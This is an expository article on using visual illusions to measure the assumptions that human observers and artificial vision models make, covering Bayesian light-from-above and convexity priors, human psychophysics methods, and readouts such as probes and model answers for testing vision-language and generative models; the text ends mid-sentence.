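# Visual illusions as tests of what vision models have learned to assume

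## How can an illusion reveal what a visual system assumes?

*Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) defines a visual illusion as a systematic difference between how something looks and what a ruler, a photometer or a clock would show. Psychologists have long used illusions to study vision because people tend to make the same errors on the same figures, and the direction of the errors often points to an assumption that human vision makes, such as that light comes from overhead or that solid things bulge outward. Researchers now show similar pictures to artificial vision systems to find out which regularities those systems have learned from their training data. The reasoning behind both kinds of experiment goes back to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the 1860s described seeing as unconscious inference, in which the brain uses what it already knows about the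 world to fill in the incomplete data from the eye.

### One disc, two scenes

A grey disc that is bright at the top and darkens smoothly towards the bottom looks like a bump to most people, but it could equally depict a dent. The shading fits either a bump lit from above, whose top faces the lamp, or a dent lit from below, whose upper wall faces down towards the lamp. In *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, Adams and Elder (2014) rendered convex and concave versions of the same shapes without cast shadows or light bouncing between surfaces. The two versions produced identical images, so such an image alone cannot determine which shape it depicts.

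The disc is an example of a general problem. Light from a three-dimensional scene lands on a flat surface, so the image loses depth. A circle tilted away from the viewer can cast exactly the same outline as an ellipse seen head-on (Geisler and Kersten, *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, 2002). Infinitely many objects, differing in shape, size, orientation and colour, could have produced any given image (Mamassian and Landy, *Interaction of visual prior constraints*, 2001). Yet people rarely notice the ambiguity, and they mostly agree about what they see. Something besides the image must be narrowing the choice, and it must be much the same from person to person.

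Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives this extra ingredient a definite place. For a scene S and an image I,

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I).

The prior, P(S), is how probable a scene is before the image comes in. The likelihood, P(I | S), is how probable the image would be if that scene were real. The posterior, P(S | I), is how probable the scene is given the image, and P(I) scales the posteriors so that they add up to one. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2011), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, describe an "ideal observer" that multiplies prior by likelihood for every possible scene and, in the simplest version, picks the scene with the highest posterior.

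In *Where is the light?*, Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009) analysed images of shaded shapes. Each image fits only two scenes, a convex shape lit from one direction and a concave shape lit from the opposite direction. Every other combination of shape and light has a likelihood of zero, and the two remaining scenes keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. If shape and light are independent, the prior for a scene is the prior for its shape times the prior for its light.

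As an example with invented numbers, suppose that light can come only from above or below. An observer has a mild surface convexity prior, which is a tendency to see an ambiguous surface as bulging rather than hollow, and gives "convex" a prior probability of c = 0.6. The observer also has a light-from-above prior and gives "light from above" a probability of a = 0.8.

| Shape | Light | Prior probability | Resulting image |
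|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | Above | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Bright top |
| Dent | Below | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | Bright top |
| Bump | Below | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | Bright bottom |
| Dent | Above | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | Bright bottom |

A disc with a bright top rules out the two scenes that would have made its bottom bright, so

P(convex | bright top) = ca / (ca + (1 − c)(1 − a)) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86.

Turn the picture upside down, and the calculation becomes

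P(convex | bright bottom) = c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a) = 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27.

Turning the picture upside down is enough to change the best guess to a dent. Similarly, a crater looks like a hill when its photograph is inverted. The physics of shading is the same in both orientations, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.27 comes entirely from the assumption about light. If a is 0.5, both orientations give 0.6.

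The perceived shape does not always flip, though. Adams and Elder report that a shaded object shown alone looks convex whichever way its shading runs. The formula allows for this because "convex" remains more probable in both orientations whenever c exceeds a. (With c = 0.9, the upside-down disc still comes out convex, with probability 0.69.) The reversal appears when two discs with opposite shading stand side by side. Under one lamp, they cannot both be bumps, so the preference for bumps cancels out and the assumed position of the lamp determines which disc looks like the bump. Experimenters rely on such arrangements to measure the two priors separately.

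### Illusions and ordinary mistakes

If the four scenes occurred with the frequencies in the table, the observer's rule, "bright top means bump, bright bottom means dent", would be right in 0.48 + 0.32 = 80% of cases, and no other rule that used only the image would do better. All the errors would fall on the scenes lit from below. An experimenter who showed the observer only those scenes would find it wrong every time, in a predictable direction, even though it was following the best rule available. Kersten and colleagues make this point when they say that an ideal observer may "see" illusions.

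Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, define an illusion as a case where the true source of an image differs from its most likely source, given the observer's past experience. On this view, the same process produces both illusions and correct perceptions, and the result depends on how typical the scene is. The convexity prior is sensible for a similar reason. Solid objects are convex overall, as Liu and Todd (2004) note, so convex patches of surface are more common than concave ones.

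Many errors have nothing to do with assumptions. Blur can hide a small difference between two lines. Noise can make an observer judge a line too long on one trial and too short on the next. A child who does not know the word "concave" will do badly on questions about dents. Turning the picture upside down does not reverse these errors, and making the real difference larger or the question plainer will often remove them.

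Gregory classifies illusions by cause. A mirage comes from the bending of light on its way to the eye, and an after-image from the loss of pigment in the retina. In the illusions that Gregory calls cognitive, the eyes and nerves work normally, but the brain applies knowledge that does not fit what the person is looking at. Gregory counts the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines that look unequal because of the fins at their ends, as cognitive, arguing that the fins mimic the perspective of the corners of rooms and houses. In the café wall, rows of offset dark and light tiles make parallel lines seem to converge. Gregory attributes this to disturbed signals, because the effect vanishes when the mortar lines are brighter than the light tiles or dimmer than the dark ones. But Gregory calls the classification tentative and concedes that many illusions have no established explanation. Before treating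 an illusion as evidence of an assumption, researchers therefore need to show which assumption causes it, ideally by changing the picture in a way that should reverse the effect.

Noise and assumptions can also work together. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, showed that a wide range of odd effects follow from assuming that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more likely than fast ones. For example, a thin rhombus sliding sideways seems to move diagonally at low contrast and horizontally at high contrast. Geisler and Kersten recount that psychologists had typically attributed such effects to some imprecise neural mechanism. On the Bayesian account, low contrast makes the measurement less reliable, so the prior expectation of slow motion counts for more. This prior gives the error a consistent direction, whereas noise alone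 would only make the judgement less precise.

### The hollow mask

Some pictures put two assumptions in conflict. The classic case is the inside of a face mask, lit from above. Its shading fits either a hollow face lit from above or an ordinary protruding face lit from below. Mamassian and Landy explain that an observer who expects faces to be convex and light to come from above must give up one of those expectations. People see a normal face lit from below, so the expectation that faces are convex overrides the expectation that light comes from above.

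The formula for the disc also applies to the mask, with f as the prior probability that a face is convex. The mask is equivalent to a disc with a bright bottom, so the convex interpretation is more probable when f(1 − a) > (1 − f)a, which simplifies to f > a. With a = 0.8 and f = 0.99, the posterior for a convex face is 0.96. If shading is the only cue, the illusion shows that f exceeds a, but it doesn't measure either value. Similarly, a disc whose apparent shape flips when it is turned upside down shows that a exceeds c.

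Which assumption dominates depends on the picture and how it is viewed. *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows* describes an experiment on shaded disks in which the preference for seeing shapes as convex "totally overturned" the assumption of light from above. The weaker assumption still has an effect. Hoffmann and Sebald (2007) report that the hollow-mask illusion is stronger when the mask is lit from below, which makes the illusory face seem lit from above. Mamassian and Landy's experiment on embossed stripes set the assumption of light from above against the assumption that the viewer looks down on things. As they raised the contrast of the shading, their eight observers' judgements shifted towards what the light assumption predicted.

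Psychologists disagree about which assumption makes a hollow mask look convex. Gregory credits knowledge of faces in particular. Hill and Bruce (1993), in *Independent Effects of Lighting, Orientation, and Stereopsis on the Hollow-Face Illusion*, measured the strength of the illusion by the distance at which it appeared or disappeared as observers walked away from the mask or towards it. Upright faces gave a stronger illusion than inverted ones, but inverted masks still produced it to some extent, which suggests a general preference for convexity. Rogers and Hughes (2023), in *The turn of the dice*, tested large hollow dice. Observers approaching with both eyes open typically saw ordinary, solid dice until they were about 100 to 150 cm away, and most of those using one eye did so until they were within about 50 cm. Rogers and Hughes conclude that a bias towards convex shapes explains both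 the dice and the masks. Hill and Johnston (2007), in *The hollow-face illusion*, attribute the illusion to a convexity preference, but say that a familiar object in its typical orientation, shading and colouring greatly enhances it. Their account fits the inverted-mask results best, since a pure face account predicts no illusion from an unfamiliar hollow object and a pure convexity account doesn't explain why upright faces produce a stronger one.

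At close range, the two eyes' views differ enough to make a convex face a poor explanation of the data, so the likelihood outweighs the prior. But knowing that the mask is hollow does not stop people from seeing a face that sticks out. Gregory takes this as a sign that what a person knows in words is largely separate from the knowledge that vision uses.

### The artificial systems

A convolutional network applies small filters at every position in an image, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere. Later layers combine these responses into larger, more complex patterns. The network is traditionally trained to classify labeled photographs. It outputs a probability for each possible label, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the correct one. The labels don't give the position of the light source, so the network learns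 about shading only as far as shading helps it classify the photographs.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information from patches anywhere in the image through an operation called attention. Its design puts less emphasis on neighbouring pixels than a convolutional network's does. Engineers call such built-in leanings "inductive biases", and *ConvCue* (2026) adds a convolutional branch to a transformer-based system to supply complementary ones. Either kind of network can serve as a vision encoder, which turns an image into numerical features for other software to use. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) groups encoders by how they learned. Language-supervised encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP 2 learn to match pictures with their captions. Self-supervised encoders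 learn without captions or labels, for example by producing similar features for different crops of one photograph. Reconstruction-based encoders learn by rebuilding the image.

A generative image model learns to produce pictures. In the common "diffusion" design, training adds random noise to an image and adjusts the model to predict that noise, so that the finished model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step. Averaged over many noise samples ε and noise levels t, the prediction error for an image x is

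L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²,

where x_t is the noisy image and ε̂ is the model's guess at the noise. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, uses this error, or its counterpart in related designs, as a stand-in for how improbable an image is under the distribution that a model has learned. It is a rough stand-in: deleting a cast shadow can lower the error even though the scene becomes less natural, because a simpler picture is easier to predict. Fukiage therefore compares pairs of images that contain the same elements in different arrangements.

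The "prior" that a generative model learns is the probability of images, P(I) in Bayes' theorem, whereas the priors in the disc example are probabilities of scenes. In the invented world of the table, discs with bright tops make up 56% of the images. Swapping the two numbers, so that c = 0.8 and a = 0.6, gives 56% again. A model could therefore reproduce that share exactly, and we still couldn't tell from the share alone whether the imbalance came mostly from overhead light or mostly from bumps.

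A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a typical three-part layout: a vision encoder, a small "projector" that converts the encoder's features into the format of word inputs, and a language model that processes the converted features together with the question. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, one piece of a word at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that in the open model LLaVA, the projector first learns from captioned images while the encoder and language model stay fixed. A second stage trains on instructions paired with suitable responses, many written by another language model, GPT-4. The language model has usually trained on a large amount of text, including textbook accounts of illusions, before it receives its first image.

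A classifier has no output for "convex", so an experimenter needs a readout, which is a way to get a judgement from the system. The readout can be the written answer for a vision-language model, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activations) for an encoder, or the prediction error for a generative model.

A visual system "assumes" light from above if, given an image that fits two scenes equally well, it regularly settles on the scene lit from overhead, and its judgement of shape changes accordingly when the image is turned upside down. The word describes how the system resolves ambiguity and does not imply that anything inside it represents a light source. The same caution applies to people. Adams and Elder found that a Bayesian model fits their observers well, but they leave open whether people form an explicit estimate of the lighting. Corney and Lotto trained small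 networks on artificial scenes, and one well-known brightness illusion appeared only in the networks trained on scenes with surfaces at different depths. They warn against concluding that those networks represented depth.

Saying that a system assumes something does not imply that it has visual experience. When a vision-language model reports that one line looks longer, the line may look longer to the model, or the model may have only learned how people describe such figures. Watanabe (2026) states in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* that the study's 460,800 answers cannot distinguish these possibilities. A claim about an assumption does not require settling that question, but it does require evidence that the response depends on the ambiguous shading. If tested only on bright-topped discs, a model that says "convex" to every picture would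 give the same answers as one that assumes light from above.

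## How are the assumptions about light and convexity measured in people?

Psychologists rotate the picture through a full circle and record how people's answers change with the angle, in order to separate an assumption about light from a general tendency to answer "convex".

### The rotation procedure

*Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa, 2021) used a "honeycomb" of seven grey hexagons with shaded edges. Under a single light, the central hexagon looks convex when its six neighbours look concave, and vice versa. On each trial, the honeycomb appeared for half a second at one of 24 angles, 15° apart, and the participant pressed a key to report whether the central hexagon looked convex or concave. Each angle appeared 20 times, making 480 trials.

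Croydon, Karaminis and colleagues (2017), in *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children*, turned the same task into a game in which children helped a cartoon bee decide which cells needed filling with honey. Cells that looked hollow needed filling, so the children did not have to know the word "concave".

Both teams then fitted a curve to each person's share of "convex" answers at each angle θ:

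P(convex | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(θ))), where f(θ) = k₀ + k₁ cos θ + k₂ sin θ.

The angle θ is zero when the picture is upright and shaded as if lit from directly overhead. The function f(θ) is the logarithm of the odds of answering "convex". The constant k₀ raises or lowers those odds at every angle. The cosine and sine terms add up to a single wave that peaks at the angle arctan(k₂/k₁), and this peak is the assumed direction of the light. If k₁ = 2 and k₂ = −0.65, for example, the peak is at −18°, or 18° to the left of overhead.

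The shape of this curve also follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that an observer's prior over light directions is a von Mises distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped around a circle, with its centre at μ and a concentration κ that is larger when the bell is narrower. A convex shape lit from θ and a concave shape lit from θ + 180° produce the same image, so the log odds of "convex" are

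f(θ) = log(c / (1 − c)) + 2κ cos(θ − μ),

where c is again the convexity prior. The wave peaks at μ. A firmer expectation about the light makes it taller, and a preference for convex shapes lifts the whole curve.

Stone and colleagues estimated the prior without assuming that it had this bell shape. Each observer saw four shaded discs at 36 angles and judged the one marked with a cross, making 1,152 judgements in total. All eight observers had a prior centred to the left of overhead, by 7° to 34°, with a mean of 18°. The estimates also gave some probability to light from every other direction, including below.

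Other experiments agree that the assumed light is roughly overhead, and most of them find a lean to the left:

| Experiment | Picture | Average assumed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues, in Japan | Honeycomb | 22° left |
| Stone and colleagues | Four discs | 18° left |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, in Italy | Honeycomb | 15° left |
| Croydon and colleagues, adults only | Honeycomb | 12° left |
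| Mamassian and Landy | Embossed stripes | 11° left |
| Adams and Elder | Two shaded objects | About 3° from overhead |

People vary widely around these averages. The 15 adults tested by Croydon and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 17°, larger than their average lean. Researchers have proposed handedness and reading direction as causes of the lean. But the evidence for handedness is mixed, and Kobayashi and colleagues found similar leans in readers of European languages and in Japanese readers, who read both vertically and horizontally.

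The published averages leave out a few people who do not fit the pattern. Of the 48 people Kobayashi and colleagues recruited for their two experiments, five gave answers that the curve fitted very poorly, one never saw any of the honeycombs as convex, and another answered "concave" on 97% of trials.

### Separating the two priors

Stone (2011), in *Footprints Sticking Out of the Sand (Part II)*, worked out how to estimate both priors from a single disc shown in only two orientations. The two scenes that fit the picture have equal likelihoods, so the odds of "convex" depend only on the priors.

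Let C = c / (1 − c) be the prior odds that a shape is convex, and let A = a / (1 − a) be the prior odds that light comes from above. Then

odds of "convex" upright = C × A,

odds of "convex" inverted = C / A.

Turning the picture upside down reverses the sign of the lighting assumption's effect on the log odds but doesn't change the convexity prior's effect. Multiplying the odds for the two orientations therefore gives C², which depends only on the convexity prior, and dividing the first by the second gives A², which depends only on the lighting assumption.

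The invented observer in the earlier example had odds of 0.48 / 0.08 = 6 for the upright disc and 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375 for the inverted one. The square root of 6 × 0.375 is 1.5, so the observer considers convex shapes 1.5 times as probable as concave ones. The square root of 6 / 0.375 is 4, so the observer considers light from above four times as probable as light from below. Converting these odds into probabilities gives c = 0.6 and a = 0.8, the values used in the example.

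Experimenters have to infer these odds from the share of trials on which a person answers "convex", and that takes a further assumption about how people choose their answers. Mamassian and Landy assume that this share equals the posterior probability of "convex", so an observer who gives it a probability of 0.86 will answer "convex" on 86% of trials. If the invented observer always picked the more probable scene instead, an experimenter could infer from its answers only that A is greater than C.

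In Stone's model, which falls between these two, the observer picks the more probable scene, but random noise disturbs the comparison. With the noise level that Stone used for children, the invented observer would answer "convex" on about 96% of upright trials and 16% of inverted ones. An experimenter who treated those shares as posterior probabilities would calculate c = 0.69 and a = 0.92, overstating both priors. Stone and colleagues show that the answers alone cannot determine the noise level, because a weak prior with little noise predicts the same answers as a strong prior with more noise. An estimate such as "this person gives light from above a probability of 0.8" therefore depends on the noise level the experimenter chose, although the direction of each bias and which bias is stronger do not.

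The method also assumes that shape and light are independent in the observer's prior. Stone points out that this may be false, and that an experiment on one kind of shape measures the lighting prior for that kind of shape. The children in the 2011 study had an average light-from-above prior of 0.70 for naturalistic pictures and 0.63 for embossed symbols. Stone suggests that the estimates may differ because the priors themselves differ.

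The choice of display matters even more for the convexity prior. Stone and colleagues estimated it at almost exactly 0.5 in all eight of their adults, which would mean no preference for either shape. But their display always contained two discs shaded one way and two shaded the other, so a preference for bumps cancels out, as it does with a pair of discs, and an observer with a strong convexity prior could have produced the same estimate. Stone avoided this problem with children by showing them single images. Their convexity prior was 0.51 for pictures and 0.45 for symbols, so they had no general preference for convex shapes. Liu and Todd, however, found that adults had a strong bias towards convexity and a weaker bias towards overhead light.

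Extra detail in a picture can also make people more likely to see a shape as convex without changing their priors. When Adams and Elder added a glossy highlight to one of two oppositely shaded objects, observers called the shiny object convex on 64% of trials and the matte one on 46%. Adams and Elder explain that the rim of a deep hollow can block the light that would cause a highlight, whereas nothing blocks it on a bump. A highlight is therefore evidence for a bump and changes the likelihood.

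### Competing assumptions

The convexity prior is easier to measure when the picture shows a whole surface. In *A prior for global convexity in local shape from shading*, Langer and Bülthoff (2000) rendered irregular bumpy surfaces wrapped around the outside or inside of a half-cylinder. Observers judged whether a marked point was on a hill or in a valley. The outline, cast shadows and perspective revealed whether the surface as a whole bulged outward or curved inward, so an observer who used these cues would have done equally well on both kinds of surface.

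The observers did much better on the surfaces that bulged outward. In the second experiment, Langer and Bülthoff also varied whether the light came from above or below and whether the marked patch faced upward like a floor or downward like a ceiling. They summarised the results for 12 observers with the equation

P(correct) = 0.51 + 0.10L + 0.13G + 0.11V.

L stands for light, G for global shape and V for viewpoint. Each is +1 when the scene matches what people tend to assume (light from above, a surface that bulges outward, a patch seen from above) and −1 otherwise. Changing G from −1 to +1 therefore raises accuracy by 26 percentage points, compared with 20 for L and 22 for V. The equation predicts 85% correct answers when all three match people's assumptions and 17% when none do.

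Overall accuracy was at chance, even though the pictures contained enough information to do better. Langer and Bülthoff conclude that the observers relied on the shading around the marked point and on their assumptions, and ignored the other cues. A global assumption can affect a local judgement because reversing the surface in depth swaps the inside and outside of the cylinder and also turns hills into valleys. Someone who takes a hollow surface for a bulging one will therefore get the hills wrong too. Langer and Bülthoff also suggest that the preference might reverse for surfaces that fill most of the visual field, since these are often the inside of a room.

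The experiment by Mamassian and Landy shows that an assumption's influence also depends on the quality of the evidence it helps interpret. Observers saw a picture of a surface with alternating narrow and wide strips, crossed by painted lines, and reported which strips bulged towards them. Anyone who assumed light from above could tell from the shading on the strips' edges, while anyone who assumed they were looking down on the surface could tell from the curves of the painted lines. In one orientation, both assumptions implied that the narrow strips bulged. When the picture was turned by 180°, both implied that the wide strips bulged. At 90°, the two assumptions implied different answers, and the observers' responses were close to evenly split.

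Mamassian and Landy tested nine combinations of contrast at 24 orientations. Stronger shading favoured the light assumption, and stronger contrast in the painted lines moved the peak of the answers towards the angle that the viewpoint assumption predicted. In the best-fitting model, each assumption became stronger when its own cue had more contrast and weaker when the other cue did. Mamassian and Landy acknowledge that this departs from the simplest Bayesian account, in which the prior stays fixed and only the likelihood changes from picture to picture. It also means that a person's light assumption doesn't have a single strength that carries over from one set of pictures to another.

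### Visual search

Experimenters can also test for the assumption about light without asking anyone about shape. In a visual search task, a person looks for the one disc shaded in the opposite direction from the others. If the others look like dents, the odd one looks like a bump, which should make it easy to find.

*Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* (2007) notes that people usually find the odd disc more efficiently when the shading runs vertically than when it runs from side to side. Turning every disc by 90° does not change the difference in brightness between the target and the rest, so brightness alone cannot explain the advantage. A vertical gradient fits the assumption that light comes from above or below, and gives a clearer impression of depth. Experimenters can also find the assumed direction of the light by testing many angles. *Directional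 Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows* describes a 1998 experiment by Sun and Perona in which people were fastest when the light seemed to come from 30° to 60° to the left of vertical.

Search times also reflect where people tend to look. Smith, Szelest and colleagues (2014), in *Native reading direction influences lateral biases in the perception of shape*, found that people who read from left to right searched fastest when the light came from the upper left, whereas people who read from right to left did not show this bias. But the left-to-right readers were also faster at finding targets in the upper left of the picture. A habit of attending to that side could therefore account for part of their apparent assumption about light.

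### Which side of an edge is the object?

Psychologists also use "convexity" for a second assumption, about outlines. When a curved line divides a picture into two regions, people tend to see one region as an object with a shape (the figure) and the other as background that continues behind it. The figure convexity preference is the tendency to see the region whose outline bulges outward as the figure.

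This preference is different from the surface convexity prior. A bowl seen from directly above has a convex outline but a concave surface, so someone could see it as the figure and still correctly see that it is hollow. A flat paper circle has a convex outline but no relief. The two are also tested differently, because turning a shaded disc upside down swaps its two possible interpretations, while an outline's convex side stays convex. To test the outline preference, experimenters instead swap the colours of the two regions and put the convex one on the left in half of the pictures and on the right in the rest.

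Kanizsa and Gerbino regarded convexity as the main cue to which region is the figure, and most people who look at a row of alternating convex and concave regions see the convex ones as objects. Peterson and Salvagio, in *Inhibitory competition in figure-ground perception*, showed that this preference is weak for a single edge. They flashed pictures for a tenth of a second and asked whether a red probe lay on or off the figure. According to *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects* (Peterson and Campbell, 2023), people chose the convex side only slightly more often than chance when there were two regions, and 85% to 90% of the time when there were eight. The number of regions mattered only when all the concave regions had the same colour.

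Later results show a similar contrast between simple and repeated patterns. In *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences in an individual*, control participants chose the convex region on 55.7% of trials, which was not reliably different from chance. In *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, which used strips of alternating textured regions, ten observers saw 87% of convex regions as figures.

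A Bayesian explanation needs a second assumption to account for the effect of colour. Goldreich and Peterson built a model observer that expects objects to be convex and backgrounds to have a single colour, and it reproduced the effect of adding regions. When the concave regions share a colour, the model can treat them as parts of one background that continues behind a row of objects. Percentages from a row of eight regions therefore measure the two assumptions together and overstate how much convexity contributes on its own.

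The effect also takes time to develop. When Peterson and Campbell showed a patterned image immediately after the display, people chose the convex side about equally often with two regions (53%) and eight (57%). When they waited a tenth of a second before showing the patterned image, the shares were 55% and 71%. They attribute the delay to signals that return from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones.

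Experiments on this preference are hard to compare because researchers have never agreed on a definition of a convex region. Tanrıkulu and Singh (2024) found in *Everyone knows what convexity is* that the literature uses the term inconsistently. Results can also depend on the contours used. In *Perceptual representation and effectiveness of local figure–ground cues in natural contours*, people judged small patches of contour from natural images, and the side they chose depended on how far the contour closed around a region. Convexity, measured as curvature at the centre of the patch, had no significant effect of its own.

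### How firm is the light assumption?

Shading experiments deliberately leave the direction of the light ambiguous, which gives the prior as much influence as possible. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* (Proulx, 2014) describes how Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011) tested the assumption of light from above against conflicting lighting cues from an object's surroundings. The surroundings had the larger effect, and even barely perceptible cues could override the assumption, as we would expect if the prior were weak. If the prior odds for light from above are 4, as in the invented example, any cue more than four times as probable under light from below as under light from above will reverse the conclusion.

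Lighting in the room can also affect how people interpret shading in a picture. Proulx printed shaded discs on paper and asked people which ones looked like bumps and which like cavities, without mentioning light. Under an overhead lamp, all five participants answered as if the discs were lit from above. When another 14 people did the task in a dark room with a lamp below the paper, only 48% of their answers fitted light from above. The share was 35% for a further nine people, tested with a board between the lamp and the paper so that the lamp could not change how the discs looked. The groups were small, and individuals varied widely, as some followed the lamp and others ignored it. Still, the result gives experimenters a reason to test people in the dark, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. The children in Stone's study sat in rooms with natural light from overhead, which may have raised the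 estimates of their light-from-above prior.

Asking people to choose between "convex" and "concave" may encourage them to assume that the light comes from a particular place. Mazzilli and Schofield (2013), in *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases*, avoided this by showing people images of random noise. They told seven observers that one of two images on each trial contained a faint bump, although neither did. Adding up the images an observer chose and subtracting those they rejected gives a picture of what the observer was looking for. Someone who imagines a bump lit from above should favour images that happen to be brighter just above the centre. Only about half of the observers' pictures had their bright spot there. The sample is too small to estimate firmly how common the assumption of light from above is, but the result suggests that a clearly shaded picture brings out an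 assumption that some people would not otherwise apply.

Even in people who assume overhead light, the assumed direction can depend on what they are asked to judge. Kobayashi and colleagues also showed the participants in their honeycomb task two copies of the same grey panel side by side, one rotated by 180°, and asked which looked darker. People tend to pick the one that seems to face upward, presumably because the visual system expects an upward-facing surface to receive more light and attributes some of its brightness to the lighting. The researchers repeated the comparison at many angles so that they could calculate an assumed light direction from these answers as well.

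In the first experiment, the average direction was 22° to the left in the shape task and 1° to the left in the lightness task. In the second, the averages were 15° to the left and 1° to the right. People with a strong lean in one task did not tend to have a strong lean in the other (the correlation in the first experiment was 0.05). A correlation from 20 people is imprecise, but the difference between the averages appeared in both experiments. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the visual system uses separate lighting priors for shape and for lightness.

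An earlier study by Adams, which Kobayashi and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. The light directions calculated from shape judgements, visual search and judgements of surface reflectance were positively correlated across people. But Adams asked whether differences in brightness came from the lighting or the paint, while Kobayashi and colleagues asked only which surface looked darker. Adams's question requires people to think about the light, which may be why their answers agreed with their judgements of shape.

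## How is an illusion test adapted to a model?

In the honeycomb experiment, a person reports a judgement by pressing a key. To test a model, the experimenter has to choose a readout to treat as the model's judgement, then add controls to detect human-like answers that have the wrong cause.

### Five readouts

A model's written answer is the simplest measure of its response, and usually the only one available for a commercial model. It also lets experimenters ask people and models the same question. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, showed 131 people and five models a short sloping line with a column of 11 dots at the far edge of the picture, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot, but people on average chose a point between the fourth and fifth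 dots, and all five models also chose dots well below the top.

A written answer mixes the judgement with habits of answering. Watanabe and colleagues asked their question twice, once counting from the top of the column and once from the bottom. Anyone who has a single dot in mind will give two numbers that add up to 12. The answers of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, averaged 5.2 from the top and 5.4 from the bottom, which add up to only 10.6. The picture was the same both times, so the missing 1.4 dots must come from the wording or from a lean towards certain numbers. (People fell short too, by one dot.)

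A model's answers can also depend on the wording of the question and on the letters and positions of the options. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, asked models whether two parts of a figure were the same and, separately, whether they were different. One small model gave the same yes-or-no reply to both questions 47% of the time. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose the option labelled "A" nearly three times too often on hard questions, wherever "A" stood in the list. On easy questions, the models in that study chose fairly evenly among the letters. This is a problem for illusion research because ambiguous figures are hard by design. Changing the labels does not remove a preference for a position. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), arbitrary codes replaced the letters, but a Qwen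 model still chose the first image it received in 52% of calls, against an even share of 28%.

A linear probe bypasses the answer. It turns a list of internal features, f, into a probability,

p = σ(w · f + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and leaves the network itself unchanged. Watanabe and colleagues trained probes on the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using 68 variants of their picture. The probe for the target dot was off by about 0.7 dots, whereas the model's written answers were off by 4.2 and 5.6. The encoder therefore passes on enough information for a nearly correct answer, and the large error arises later. But a probe that learns from the correct answers can also learn to undo a consistent distortion, just as someone who knows that a clock runs ten minutes slow can still tell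 the time from it. The result shows that the information survives, which is a weaker claim than saying that the encoder represents the line without bias.

An experimenter can look for an assumption by training a probe on ordinary pictures and then applying it, unchanged, to ambiguous ones. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) does this with probes trained to tell objects from backgrounds in photographs. Probes trained directly on synthetic convex and concave regions identified the convex side much more accurately than the photograph-trained probes did. An encoder can evidently represent convexity without linking it closely to the distinction between object and background.

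Successful decoding also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, asked models to match a squiggle in one image with one of four squiggles in another. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly on 41% of items, but a probe at the point where the model produces its answer was right on 64%. After correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters, the gap was 21 percentage points. Zhang then deleted the part of the activations that the probe relied on and, in a separate test, amplified it. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the model was not using what the probe had found. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) draws the same distinction more generally, and attributes vision-language errors mainly to poor use of visual evidence rather than its absence. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because a more complex classifier might succeed.

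Distances between internal features require neither a question nor a trained probe. The experimenter runs two pictures through the network and compares the resulting lists of activations, a and b, often with the cosine similarity

s = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, use it to test whether networks complete hidden shapes. People see a square partly covered by a disc as a whole square behind a disc. If a network's features reflect the same completion, the covered square should be more similar to a whole square than a square with a bite taken out of it is.

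As Fukiage notes, a feature distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Turning a shaded disc upside down might change a network's features a great deal without showing which version the network treats as the bump. Comparing the disc with pictures of an unmistakable bump and dent would show the direction, but only if those pictures matched the disc in every other respect, which is hard to arrange.

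Some networks learn by filling in hidden parts of images, so an experimenter can test them by hiding a part that would look different under two interpretations. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, generated 10,000 images of darts, which are triangles with a notch cut into one side. They hid the notch and had BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches, complete the image. Filling the gap with black makes the dart a convex triangle, and filling it with white restores the notch. BEiT picks each missing patch from a fixed list of visual codes, so the difference between its scores for "black" and "white" codes gives the direction and strength of its preference.

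Completion has the advantage of using the task the network was trained on. However, a network could fill the notch with black without having a bias toward convex shapes. The notch borders the black dart on two of its three sides, so a network that only continued the nearest colour would often draw the same triangle.

For a generative model, the experimenter can compare prediction errors. Fukiage takes the error L defined earlier and calculates

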